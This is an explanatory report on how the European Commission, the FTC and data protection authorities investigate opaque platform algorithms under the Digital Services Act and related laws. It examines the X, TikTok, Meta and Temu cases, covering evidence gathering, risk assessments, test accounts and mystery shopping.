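# How regulators and courts investigate opaque algorithms, and what this predicts for advanced AI developers

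## How an investigation of an algorithm works

Public authorities investigate an algorithm when they suspect that an automated system breaks the law or harms people. The system may rank hotels, dispatch taxis, assign deliveries to couriers or pick the next video in an app. Much of the attention has gone to recommender systems, which choose and order what each user of a platform sees. Such systems are usually opaque, meaning people outside the company cannot see how they work. The authority therefore has to collect evidence about a system that it did not build and that the company it is investigating controls.

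In the European Union, the central law is the Digital Services Act (DSA). The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces it against very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and have been designated by the Commission under the Act. Every year, each of these companies must write a risk assessment that identifies and rates the harms its service may cause. It must then take mitigation measures, which are changes to the service meant to reduce those risks. Only the Commission enforces these duties, according to *The Commission takes the lead*, a survey of DSA enforcement by the law firm Loyens & Loeff. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency for consumer protection and competition, brings comparable cases under an older and much more general law. Data protection authorities, competition regulators and ordinary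 courts handle other cases.

### Three kinds of opacity

An investigator may be unable to see how an algorithm works because the company keeps it secret, because it is too complex to understand, or because it keeps changing and shows different things to different people. These obstacles usually occur together, but an investigative power that removes one may not remove the others.

The company under investigation holds the source code, the logs of what users saw, the results of its own experiments and the memos in which staff discussed them, and it treats most of this as a business secret. Without this material, outsiders can't tell what goal the engineers set for the system or what managers knew about its effects. A legal order can force the company to hand it over if the investigators know what to ask for.

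Technical complexity makes an algorithm's behaviour hard to explain, and a legal order does little to change that. Modern recommender systems are trained on records of past behaviour. During training, the software adjusts a very large set of numbers until its predictions of what people will watch or click fit those records. The system may show dieting videos to anxious teenagers even though no line of code contains a rule to do so. An investigator with the full code may still be unable to say why one person saw a particular video, and the company's own engineers may be no better able to explain it. The practical alternative is to experiment by changing one input, holding the others constant and recording the output.

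A platform's ranking algorithm is hard to investigate because it keeps changing and gives every user a different feed. Engineers revise it, and it learns from new behaviour. Investigators cannot tell from their own accounts what another user saw in the past. The company can reply to any measurement that the sample was unusual or that it has since replaced the version tested. Investigators can answer with preserved data or live access to the system, or they can run large numbers of test accounts to record what the platform shows to a given kind of user.

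### The stages of a DSA case

The European Commission has described its powers under the DSA as similar to those it has in antitrust proceedings. The fullest public record of how it uses them is the *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (European Commission, 2025) on X, formerly Twitter. The Commission found three breaches. X gave a "verified" badge to paying subscribers without meaningfully checking who they were (Article 25). Its public archive of advertisements was hard to search and unreliable (Article 39), and it obstructed researchers seeking data that was publicly visible on the site (Article 40(12)). The €120 million fine was the first under the DSA on a very large online platform, according to *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026). The case is a simple example of the procedure because the Commission didn't need to analyse X's recommender system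 to establish any of the three breaches.

A case normally starts with a request for information under Article 67. The text of the Act published by the Council of the European Union lets the Commission send a simple request or adopt a binding decision, which the recipient can challenge in court. The Commission can address either to the platform, its auditors or another business that may have relevant information. It can fine a recipient for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a simple request, but not for failing to answer. X received its first simple request on 12 October 2023, with questions about ten provisions of the Act, and answered in two batches over the next five weeks. The Commission sent five more simple requests, the last in June 2025 about changes in X's ownership structure.

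Because feeds change and records disappear, the Commission can also order a company to retain documents or data so that investigators can request them later. It issued such an order for TikTok's data on the annulled Romanian presidential election, as Matteo Fabbri recounted in Tech Policy Press' *What We Don't Know About DSA Enforcement*. Article 72, the legal basis for retention orders, also lets the Commission order a company to open its databases and algorithms and to explain them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1201* (2023), which contains the detailed rules of procedure, allows it to specify the technical interface, including real-time access and ways to extract large volumes of data. The Commission may appoint outside experts, but it must first look at any contracts they have had with the company in the preceding 24 months.

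Interviews under Article 68 require the interviewee's consent, but inspections under Article 69 can be compulsory. During an inspection, officials may enter the company's premises, copy its records, seal rooms, question staff and demand explanations of its algorithms. If the company resists, national law enforcement can help them. Where a national judge's permission is needed, the judge may check that the force is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not question whether the inspection is necessary.

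The Commission relied on much less in its investigation of X. It interviewed researchers and tested the site itself. In one test, Fabbri reports, it found that the advertising archive took 3 minutes and 20 seconds to produce any report, even an empty one, because the tool made the user's browser check for updates exactly 100 times at two seconds each. A French research institute had searched the archive for advertisements shown to a sample of French users and found only 58% of them, and the Commission's own research later supported that result. All of this is outcome testing, which means judging a system by what it produces without reading its code.

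The Commission can use its investigative powers before it formally opens proceedings under Article 66, and opening them is not a finding against the company. The main legal effect is that national regulators lose their own powers over the matter and must give the Commission the information they have about it. Once proceedings are open, the Commission can also order interim measures under Article 70 if users face an urgent risk of serious damage. It opened proceedings against X on 18 December 2023.

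The Commission then issues preliminary findings, which set out the breach it suspects. The company gets at least 14 days to answer, and under Article 79 the Commission may base its final decision only on objections the company has been able to comment on. X received its preliminary findings in July 2024 and replied on 26 September, after two extensions.

To respond properly to preliminary findings, a company has to see the evidence, but some of it contains other people's secrets. The company receives the documents that the findings mention, with confidential passages blacked out. Only outside lawyers and experts it has named in advance may see the rest of the file, and they may not pass the contents on to their client. X's advisers had five working days in a room at the European Commission to read about 3,800 documents on four laptops without an internet connection. X complained that this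 crippled its defence. The Commission answered that the advisers never asked for more time and that only five of the documents had any redactions. The dispute is now part of X's appeal against the fine, as Brandstätter and Hirst (2026) reported in *X challenges EU's evidence handling in Digital Services Act court appeal*.

To settle, a company can offer commitments, which the Commission makes binding under Article 71 while declaring that it sees no further grounds for action. The Commission can reopen the case if the facts change materially, the company breaks its commitments, or the commitments were based on misleading information. Without commitments, the Commission either closes the investigation or adopts a non-compliance decision under Article 73, which is its final finding that the company broke the law. It adopted its decision against X almost two years after opening proceedings. Besides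 fining X, it gave the company 60 working days to describe how it would correct the badge and required an action plan for the archive and researchers' access.

The maximum penalties depend on what the company has done:

| Conduct | Article | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the DSA, an interim-measures order or binding commitments | 74(1) | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information; ignoring a request by decision; refusing an inspection; disobeying an order under Article 72 | 74(2) | 1% of annual income or worldwide turnover |
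| Continuing to defy a request by decision, an inspection decision, interim measures, commitments or a non-compliance decision | 76 | 5% of average daily income or turnover, per day |

The last row does not include orders under Article 72. A company that refuses such an order to give the Commission access to its algorithm risks the 1% fine but no daily penalty. An investigator who wants to threaten a daily penalty would have to ask the same questions in a request by decision.

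Findings stay confidential while an investigation is open, as the Commission's Executive Vice-President Virkkunen (2025) told the European Parliament in answer to a *Parliamentary question*. The public first saw the X decision in January 2026, through the Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives. The Commission did not release it until May, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026). Also in May, the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration in how the Commission handled a request for X's risk assessment report. The Commission had presumed that it could withhold the report without examining it individually, as Agence Europe reported in *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*. Fabbri thinks the secrecy comes more from antitrust habits than from a real danger of exposing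 business secrets, because researchers without inside access could in principle have reached most of the same results about X.

### The FTC and the data protection authorities

The FTC's main tool in consumer cases is the civil investigative demand, which requires the recipient to provide documents, written answers or testimony. The recipient can ask the agency to narrow or withdraw the demand (FTC, 2025). If the recipient still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, whereas the European Commission can impose a fine itself.

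When the FTC has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, it may issue a complaint. The most relevant law here is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. The company can settle by signing a consent order, which binds it for a set number of years but need not include an admission of liability. If it contests the complaint instead, the case goes to trial before an administrative law judge, with appeals to the full Commission and then to a federal court. The FTC can also go directly to a federal court for an injunction.

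A first breach of Section 5 usually brings no civil penalty. Penalties mainly follow when a company violates an existing order or a specific rule. The maximum was $53,088 per violation in 2025, and the total can grow quickly when many users are affected. A consent order therefore matters largely because it exposes the company to these penalties if it violates the order.

A data protection authority enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, usually within one country. Article 58 allows it to demand information, carry out audits, enter premises and obtain access to the personal data it needs. It can then order changes to the processing or ban it. A ban may hurt a company whose product runs on personal data more than a fine would. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI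 Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares that 4% with the DSA's 6% and the 3% that applies to developers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act.

### Who has to prove what

In a DSA case the Commission bears the burden of proof. It may adopt a non-compliance decision only if it finds a breach, and must close the investigation otherwise. The FTC's lawyers must also prove their case if a company contests the complaint. The GDPR makes the authority's task easier, because Article 5(2) requires a company to be able to demonstrate that it handles personal data lawfully. A company that cannot explain what its algorithm does with people's data may be found in breach for that reason alone.

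A central dispute in the X case was how much evidence the European Commission needs. X argued that nobody had tested whether the badge would deceive an average, reasonably critical European user. The Commission replied that compulsory consumer testing would be a disproportionate burden in straightforward cases, and that a "verified" label on unverified accounts is obviously deceptive. X also criticized a survey the Commission had cited, because three students and their supervisor wrote it and its American sample was small. The Commission answered that sound method matters more than academic rank, that the paper had since passed peer review, and that it was only one of many pieces of evidence.

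That answer is persuasive for a badge, which anyone can look at and compare with the checks behind it. It would be weak for a feed, because nobody can see from a screen that a ranking system harms its users. Fabbri suspects that a case about addictive design will need tools that the Commission did not use against X.

How an investigation works depends heavily on the charge. Suppose, for example, that a video app called Pomelo has 50 million users in the EU, and parents complain that it fills teenage girls' feeds with videos about extreme dieting.

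To prove that the algorithm caused harm, investigators would have to show that some girls became ill, or more ill, because of what Pomelo's system chose for them. A higher rate of eating disorders among the girls who watched the most dieting videos would not prove this, because a girl who is already ill may look for such videos and cause the system to show her more. The best evidence would come from an experiment that randomly assigned different feeds to similar girls. Pomelo runs such experiments all the time, but it measures viewing time, not health. Investigators might have to rely instead on medical studies, individual histories and internal research, and Pomelo's lawyers would offer another explanation for each.

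Proving that the output is skewed is easier and doesn't require reading the code. Investigators could open 400 test accounts, all registered to 14-year-olds, half as girls and half as boys, and program them to watch every video for the same length of time. If dieting videos made up 12% of what the girls' accounts received and 3% of what the boys' accounts received, the registered sex would be the likely cause, provided that the accounts otherwise matched and the gap persisted in repeated runs. But the test would not show that any girl was harmed, and Pomelo could fairly object that real teenagers don't watch videos the way the programmed accounts do.

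Investigators would rely mostly on documents to prove that Pomelo failed to assess a risk. Suppose the company's risk assessment rates the danger to minors' health as low and gives no figures, but emails preserved under a retention order show that its staff had counted the dieting videos in teenagers' feeds six months earlier and raised concerns. This discrepancy could support a finding even if no child fell ill and the skew had since disappeared. Pomelo might reply that the count was preliminary or that other evidence justified the low rating, and the dispute would then be about the quality of its reasoning. A finding on this ground would require Pomelo to produce a better assessment, which might not make the feed safer.

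Different laws require different proof. The FTC can find a practice unfair if it causes or is "likely to cause" substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. Under the DSA, the Commission can rely on a failure to assess a risk. It can also challenge mitigation measures, which must be reasonable, proportionate and effective. To judge whether they are effective, it will often have to go back and measure the feed.

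A case built on risk assessments also affects how companies write them. X objected that the European Commission had used statements from X's own risk assessment against it, and warned that companies would respond by including less detail. The Commission replied that if it had to ignore these documents, companies would treat them as a formality. X's worry is reasonable, since any careful lawyer would advise a client to write less if only candour could be punished. A thin assessment can itself break the law, which should deter companies from writing less, but only if the Commission can show what they left out.

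## The European Commission and TikTok's "For You" feed

TikTok's main screen is the "For You" feed, in which a recommender system shows the user one short video after another. About 170 million people in the EU use the app, according to Lievens, Shala and Verdoodt in Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026). The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok under the DSA on 19 February 2024. Much of the case depends on how the feed works and what it does to people, whereas the Commission did not need to analyse a recommender system to fine X.

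The opening decision covered subjects including addictive design, the "rabbit hole effect" of the recommender system, the safety of minors, researchers' access to data and advertising transparency. The law firm Slaughter and May lists them in *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok's “addictive design” breaches the DSA*. The Commission has dealt with them one at a time, and TikTok Lite, a version of the app that rewarded people for watching, became a separate case.

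| Subject | Preliminary findings | Position on 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising archive | May 2025 | Closed with commitments, December 2025 |
| Researchers' access to public data | October 2025 | No final decision |
| Addictive design | 6 February 2026 | No final decision |
| Minors' account settings | 24 July 2026 | No final decision |
| Rabbit holes | 6 November 2026 | No final decision |

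The advertising dispute was the easiest to settle. TikTok promised to show each advertisement in full, with its links, and to update the archive faster, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. Anyone can open the archive and check whether TikTok has kept this promise, but a promise to make the feed less harmful would be much harder to check.

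### From infinite scroll to rabbit holes

In its February findings, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission named features that keep people in the app: infinite scroll (a feed with no end), autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. The Commission argued that constant new content "rewards" users, feeds the urge to keep scrolling and puts the brain into "autopilot mode", which may lead to compulsive behaviour.

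The Commission alleged that TikTok had not adequately assessed this risk and had disregarded important signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. It also considered TikTok's mitigation measures too weak, because users can easily dismiss the screen-time tools and parental controls only work if parents have the time and skill to set them up. It wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, adapt the recommender system, and introduce effective breaks, including at night.

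The July findings were about who can see children's videos. Minors on TikTok can make their accounts public, which may expose their videos to people without an account. The feed can also recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user. In *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission called for different default settings, in line with its guidelines on the protection of minors. TikTok replied that its teen accounts already had more than 50 privacy and safety features, according to Tar's *TikTok faces EU preliminary findings over minors' account settings* (2026). This part of the case is comparatively simple to prove, since an investigator can open an account and read the settings.

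In November the Commission turned to how the feed chooses videos. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a loop in which the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more the algorithm recommends it. The loop can become harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Watching counts as interest, so a teenager who keeps watching weight-loss videos because they upset her may send much the same signal as one who enjoys them.

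TikTok offers a "not interested" button, but the Commission found that it may not be enough to change the feed. According to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over a user's choice to see less of something. The Commission suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, rely more on users' stated preferences, make the controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly. Dropping the viewing-time signal would be a large change because every video a person watches produces it, while most people seldom press a button.

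Investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and allowed by TikTok's own rules, as Martin (2026) reported in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*. Officials gave "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok" as examples of trends that can look harmless in a single video but do damage through repetition. This choice keeps the case away from arguments about censorship, but it also means the Commission has to prove that the harm comes from the sequence of videos rather than any one of them.

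### The evidence and the Commission's technical staff

The Commission said it based its February findings on TikTok's risk assessment reports, internal data and documents, and answers to multiple requests for information, as well as the scientific literature and interviews with experts in fields including behavioural addiction. The scientific literature is needed to connect the design to harm. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much weight the Commission gave each source, because it had published only a press release, not the findings themselves, when Lievens, Shala and Verdoodt wrote about them in March.

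Officials told journalists that by November the Commission had also examined about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They had spent two and a half years building their investigative tools. They would not describe the specific tests, so that platforms could not game them. One official said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

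Investigators could plausibly test a claim about what the feed shows without seeing the code. Suppose they open two identical test accounts and play body-image videos to the end on both until such videos fill half of each feed. They then press "not interested" on every body-image video in one account and never press it in the other. If the two feeds look the same again 500 videos later, the button has no lasting effect. According to Martin, the Commission concluded that the button stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly. How it reached those conclusions is not public.

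The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) has the job of supporting such work. The Commission launched it in April 2023 as part of the Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service. ECAT works closely with DG Connect, the Commission's digital policy department. Its staff inspect algorithmic systems, run technical tests on them and advise on how regulators and researchers can get access to data, according to *About ECAT* (ECAT, 2026). In an August 2024 newsletter, ECAT (2024) reported that it had contributed to DSA case investigations that summer, but it did not describe a test.

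Researchers at the Joint Research Centre have set out four kinds of study for investigating an algorithm, summarised in the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *Auditing the Algorithms* (2025):

- Risk-uncovering studies usually start with users' anecdotes and grow into a wider inquiry, often by journalists or communities of users.
- Reverse engineering studies vary the inputs systematically and record the outputs, to find out which factors drive the system's decisions.
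- Interface design studies examine how features such as reactions or layout change what people do.
- Risk-measuring studies estimate the size of a problem, such as how many users the system leads into rabbit holes.

The February findings mostly concern interface design. The rabbit-hole findings require reverse engineering to show that viewing time overrides the button, and risk measurement to show how many people this affects and how badly. The public record does not show which of these studies, if any, ECAT carried out on TikTok. Martin's account of the November briefing doesn't mention ECAT.

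TikTok, unlike the public, can examine the Commission's file. If the tests are important to the case, the Commission will have to disclose enough about them for TikTok's advisers to challenge the results. X is already challenging in court how the Commission gave X's own advisers access to the evidence, and a dispute about secret test methods could be more serious.

### How TikTok rated its own risk

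TikTok's 2025 risk assessment contains a good deal of evidence the Commission can use. It uses the term "Concentrated Content" for what the Commission calls rabbit holes. TikTok acknowledges that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may harm their wellbeing even when every video complies with its rules. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) traces how TikTok rated this risk.

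TikTok gave a single set of ratings to a category called "Online Engagement Risks", which covered Concentrated Content, extended use, social comparison and dangerous online challenges. It rated the severity "Medium-High" and the probability "Likely", which gave an inherent risk (the risk before any safeguards) of "Medium-High". After taking its safeguards into account, TikTok rated the residual risk "Medium".

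A single rating for so many dangers hides the ones that matter most here. TikTok describes the dangers for minors and adults separately, but the ratings cover both. Rabbit holes might be a high risk for 13-year-olds while social comparison is a low risk for adults, and the overall rating could still be "Medium". Readers also can't tell which safeguard lowered the rating. Article 34 of the DSA requires a company to consider whether and how the design of its recommender system influences each risk. Isola found little information on how TikTok had examined what people see after they watch a first video on a sensitive theme.

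TikTok supported the lower rating with even weaker evidence, the number of videos it had removed. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, it removed 20,766 videos under its suicide and self-harm policy and 57,325 under its policy on dangerous activities and challenges, all after user reports. These figures come from *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026), which compares companies' risk assessments with documents from US lawsuits. But TikTok's main safeguard against rabbit holes applies to videos it does not remove, so the removal figures would be the same whether a teenager saw one permitted video about loneliness that evening or 200. Isola makes the same objection, and it is hard to see how TikTok could answer it without different data.

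TikTok also reported that 2,619,937 EU users had filtered out hashtags or keywords as of March 2025, or about 1.5% of 170 million users. This low share could mean that few people need the filter or that few can find it. The figure also doesn't show whether the filter changed what its users saw.

TikTok can argue that it openly named the risk. The Commission accepts that the company identified some of the problems, but this candour has made it easier to argue that the analysis should have gone further. X warned of this effect when it objected to having its own risk assessments used against it. TikTok can also argue that nobody told it how to measure the risk. As Slaughter and May pointed out in a client briefing, the Commission has published guidance on protecting minors under Article 28 but none on addictive design under Articles 34 and 35. Even so, Article 35 requires mitigation measures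 to be effective, and a company can hardly know whether they are if it measures something other than the risk. The Commission used outside tests to challenge a risk assessment by Temu, an online marketplace, and that case ended in a fine.

### Dispersion and how to measure it

TikTok's main safeguard, called dispersion, is meant to keep its models from recommending a run of similar videos on themes that are allowed but may become a problem when someone watches them repeatedly. These include borderline extreme dieting and fitness, and mental health narratives. TikTok has not disclosed how much repetition it tolerates, saying only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information".

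A dispersion system generally has to recognise the theme of each video from its images, sound, text or hashtags. After the recommender system has ranked the videos a user is most likely to watch, the dispersion system must move or drop some of them so that the same theme doesn't return too soon. Both steps can fail. If the dispersion system misses a third of the dieting videos, the recommender system can keep serving those without limit, and a user who watches them to the end will get more.

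The rule may also be too loose. A rule against showing two dieting videos in a row would still let dieting videos fill half the feed. If the limit were one in five, someone who watched 500 videos in a day could still see 100 about dieting. TikTok could truthfully report that its system had broken up every cluster even if the Commission was right that the user was in a rabbit hole.

To find out whether dispersion works, investigators would have to measure what share of each user's feed deals with a sensitive theme and how long that share stays high. They would need these figures for the most exposed 1% of users, broken down by age, because most people may never enter a rabbit hole and an average over all users would be misleading. Human reviewers would also need to label a random sample of videos to find out how many the system fails to recognise. Isola adds the questions of whether the videos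 become more extreme over time and whether such sequences keep people in the app longer.

The best test is an experiment that compares similar users with and without the safeguard. TikTok has already run one. According to a confidential 2023 company document described in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026), TikTok switched off the safeguard for 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, to create a control group. In the document, the company called the decision "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact" on daily active users and other core metrics.

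One member of the control group was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York who died by suicide in February 2022, within a month of being assigned to it. TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos he had watched in his last two weeks, about 540 a day. It found that 73% contained themes such as sadness or personal struggles, and that nearly 10% of all the videos broke its rules, according to a letter to TikTok published by Senator Blackburn's office (2026). Even if every video that broke the rules also contained these themes, at least 63% of what he watched contained them and was allowed, so perfect enforcement of the rules would have left most of this material in his feed.

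This record cannot show whether the safeguard would have changed what he saw, let alone saved him. Comparing users with and without the safeguard could show whether it changed what users in general saw. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked TikTok for the complete results, including any differences between the two groups. TikTok had said that the test was routine and that it has since changed how it runs such tests, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok kept 10% of US users out* (2026).

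If the Commission obtained similar results for European users, they would be far better evidence than any number of removed videos, and probably better than its own sample. At Nasca's rate of viewing, one person would see 20,000 videos in 37 days, so the value of the sample depends on how investigators chose the accounts and videos. But such experiments raise an ethical problem, because some people have to go without the protection. The Commission wants TikTok to test its algorithm regularly and will have to decide whether those tests may include minors.

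### TikTok's reply and the science of compulsive use

TikTok rejects the findings. In February a spokesperson called them a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and promised to challenge them by every means available (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In November the company called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distorted the platform's architecture. It also said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see.

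The remark about architecture may prove important. The Commission claims that pressing the button fails to change the feed because the algorithm puts viewing time above the user's choice. Test accounts can show that the button fails, but they are less good at showing why. TikTok might reply that its system weighs hundreds of signals and has no such order of priority. The Commission would then need internal documents or an explanation from engineers to support its account, or it could retreat to the simpler claim that the button doesn't work well enough.

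The February findings raise a different difficulty because they depend on the science of compulsive use. Studies have linked problematic social media use, which disrupts sleep, school or other parts of daily life, to anxiety, depression and disordered eating. Much of this evidence is correlational and does not prove cause. Researchers also disagree about what drives compulsive use. Some emphasise conditioning by unpredictable rewards, while others emphasise existing mental health problems or social circumstances. Few would blame a single feature such as infinite scroll. Carolina Are, a social media researcher at the London School of Economics, told Stokel-Walker that courts and policymakers now want to test whether "addictive" is the correct term.

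TikTok's own employees have called the app addictive. Internal documents released in US lawsuits describe compulsive use as "rampant" and mention "the variability of rewards (which is what makes the app so addictive)", as Chapman and Steinberg recount. These remarks are not clinical findings. Most of the released documents support the plaintiffs' arguments, many are undated or several years old, and the data often cover only US users. The documents are better evidence of what TikTok was able to measure. Its internal studies found that 19% of users aged 13 to 15 and 25% of those aged 16 and 17 were active between midnight and 5 a.m. The Commission accuses TikTok of disregarding night-time use by minors, among other indicators, in its risk assessment.

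The same documents help explain why the screen-time tools might be weak. TikTok's leadership was willing to accept a 5% drop in the time minors and excessive users spent in the app, and product teams monitored the tools against that limit. The most active tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spent more than four hours a day on TikTok, so a 5% cut would have reduced their use by about 12 minutes a day. In one set of experiments, the tools reduced minors' use by only about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends.

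The Commission may not have to settle the scientific dispute to win. Article 34 requires companies to assess "actual or foreseeable" negative effects, so a serious and plausible risk can be enough to require a proper assessment. The Commission's demand for a redesign is harder to defend. Slaughter and May asked what the Commission must prove before it can force a platform to change its design in ways that may worsen its performance, and whether complying with the DSA can require companies to discourage people from using their products. The DSA doesn't ban engaging products, and the measures it requires must be proportionate. For infinite scroll, the Commission would need to explain why milder measures, such as a break that users can't dismiss, would not be enough. The rabbit-hole findings are easier to defend because they concern particular kinds of content and don't depend on calling anyone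 addicted, but the Commission still has to show that seeing so much of this content harms people.

### Instagram, Facebook and the wait for a decision

On 10 July 2026 the Commission made very similar preliminary findings against Meta in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). It objected to the same four features and listed the same kinds of evidence as in the TikTok case. It accused Meta of disregarding information about minors' use at night and about how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to excessive use. It found that teenagers could easily dismiss even Meta's default time limits for them. The Commission was also critical of tips and links on a separate "safety centre" page.

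The Commission demanded slightly more than it had in February. It wanted Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommender systems "less engagement-oriented". A separate inquiry into rabbit holes on Instagram and Facebook was still open in July. The two cases on addictive design rest on nearly the same reasoning, so a court ruling against the Commission in one would probably weaken the other.

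As of 9 November 2026, the Commission had not adopted a non-compliance decision against TikTok. TikTok can still reply in writing, and the Commission must consult the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators. In its case against X, the Commission took about 17 months to go from preliminary findings to a fine. At that pace, it would decide on TikTok's addictive design in July 2027 and on rabbit holes in April 2028, not counting any appeal.

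In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told journalists that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision. If it becomes law, the Commission could enforce it by establishing which signals a platform uses, without having to prove how the feed affects children's health. To identify those signals, however, it might need access to the algorithm, which it managed without in the TikTok case.

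## The Temu fine: judging a risk assessment by outside tests

Temu is a Chinese-owned online marketplace where independent sellers offer goods directly to consumers. On 28 May 2026 the European Commission fined it €200 million, the largest DSA fine until then. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had failed to properly identify and assess the risk that buyers would come across illegal products. To show this, the Commission had a testing organisation buy products on Temu and check whether they were safe.

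The Commission designated Temu as a very large online platform in May 2024, the same month that BEUC, an umbrella group of European consumer organisations, filed a complaint against it. Temu then had four months to comply with the strictest duties in the Act. By September it had 92 million monthly users in the EU, according to PPC Land's *EU hits Temu with €200m DSA fine over illegal product risk failures*. It submitted its first risk assessment at the end of that month.

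The Commission sent Temu requests for information in June and on 11 October 2024. In the second, it demanded internal documents on how Temu dealt with traders who sold illegal products and then reappeared, and details of its recommender systems. Temu had ten days to answer, according to EU Reporter's *Digital Services Act*. The Commission opened proceedings on 31 October, issued preliminary findings in July 2025 and adopted its decision ten months later, much faster than in the case against X.

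### Three faults in the 2024 assessment

The Commission objected that Temu had used general information about e-commerce risks instead of evidence about its own service, such as product tests and public reports. Temu had also seriously underestimated how often EU consumers were likely to encounter illegal items. Finally, it had not properly assessed how the design of its service could spread those items, including through its recommender systems and influencers who promote its products.

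The poor sources help explain the underestimate. If 5% of all products sold online were illegal, for example, the share on a marketplace with weak checks might still be 30%, and a company that looked only at the sector average would not discover this.

An official could tell from reading the assessment that Temu had used general sources and neglected its own design. But to show that Temu had underestimated the risk, the Commission needed its own evidence of how common illegal products were. In its announcement, the Commission gives neither Temu's estimate nor a figure of its own, so outsiders cannot tell how far apart they were.

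The Commission criticised the influencer programme, which pays creators a commission on the sales they bring in. It had never before acknowledged influencer marketing as a risk factor under this part of Article 34, according to Catalina Goanta, who studies affiliate marketing at Utrecht University (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*). A creator might recommend an unsafe charger to followers on another platform, and the resulting orders might lead Temu's recommender system to show it to more people. Temu would miss both effects if it counted only illegal listings on its own site.

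### What the mystery shoppers found

In a mystery shopping exercise, investigators buy products as ordinary customers would, so the seller doesn't know that anyone will test them. An independent testing organisation, which the Commission has not named in its announcement, did this on Temu. The published results cover chargers and baby toys:

- A "very high percentage" of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests.
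- A "high percentage" of the baby toys posed risks of medium to high severity. Some contained chemicals above the legal limits, and others had detachable parts that could suffocate a child.

The Commission has not published exact failure rates or the number of products tested. It also used data from customs and market surveillance authorities, which check goods at the border and on sale. These data showed high rates of non-compliance in the categories tested, but the Commission has not published those figures either.

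Consumer groups in France, Denmark and Germany tested 81 products from Temu and its competitor SHEIN, and 59 of them (73%) failed European safety standards (Soares, 2026, *Black Friday Comes With a Price as EU Tightens Scrutiny*). BEUC also found toys on Temu with up to 240 times the legal limit of phthalates, chemicals linked to reproductive harm. It published those results in February 2025, five months after Temu submitted its assessment, so Temu could not have used them, although it could have bought and tested some toys itself.

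These sources agree, which makes it hard to believe that unsafe products were rare on Temu. But customs officers often pick parcels they suspect, and consumer groups tend to test products they are worried about. The failure rate in these samples may be much higher than the rate among all products on Temu.

### Why the Commission didn't need the ranking algorithm

Safety law sets limits for chargers and toys, and a laboratory can measure whether a product meets them. The result does not depend on why Temu's recommender system showed the product to a particular buyer. Investigators can keep the charger and test it again if Temu disputes the result, whereas a TikTok feed may have changed by the next day. The Commission has no comparable legal limit on how many dieting videos a teenager may see when the videos themselves are permitted.

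Mystery shopping also works when a company doesn't cooperate, because investigators can buy a charger through the ordinary app. In a separate case about foreign subsidies, the Commission preliminarily found that Temu had not cooperated properly with an unannounced inspection in December 2025, according to a Commission text reposted by 1848.

The Commission's task was also easier because it accused Temu of assessing the risk badly. It had to show only that illegal products were common, that Temu had underestimated the risk, and that Temu had not properly examined the role of its own design. It did not have to prove that the recommender system made the risk worse.

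The product tests do not establish how often an ordinary buyer encounters an unsafe product. Suppose Temu offers 1,000 chargers and 400 are unsafe. About 40% of a random sample would fail. But if the recommender system favours established brands, perhaps 10% of the chargers that buyers see are unsafe, and if it favours the cheapest chargers, the figure might be 80%. The Commission concluded that consumers are "very likely" to encounter illegal items. That is a claim about what buyers see, so it matters how the mystery shoppers chose their products, which the Commission has not explained in its announcements.

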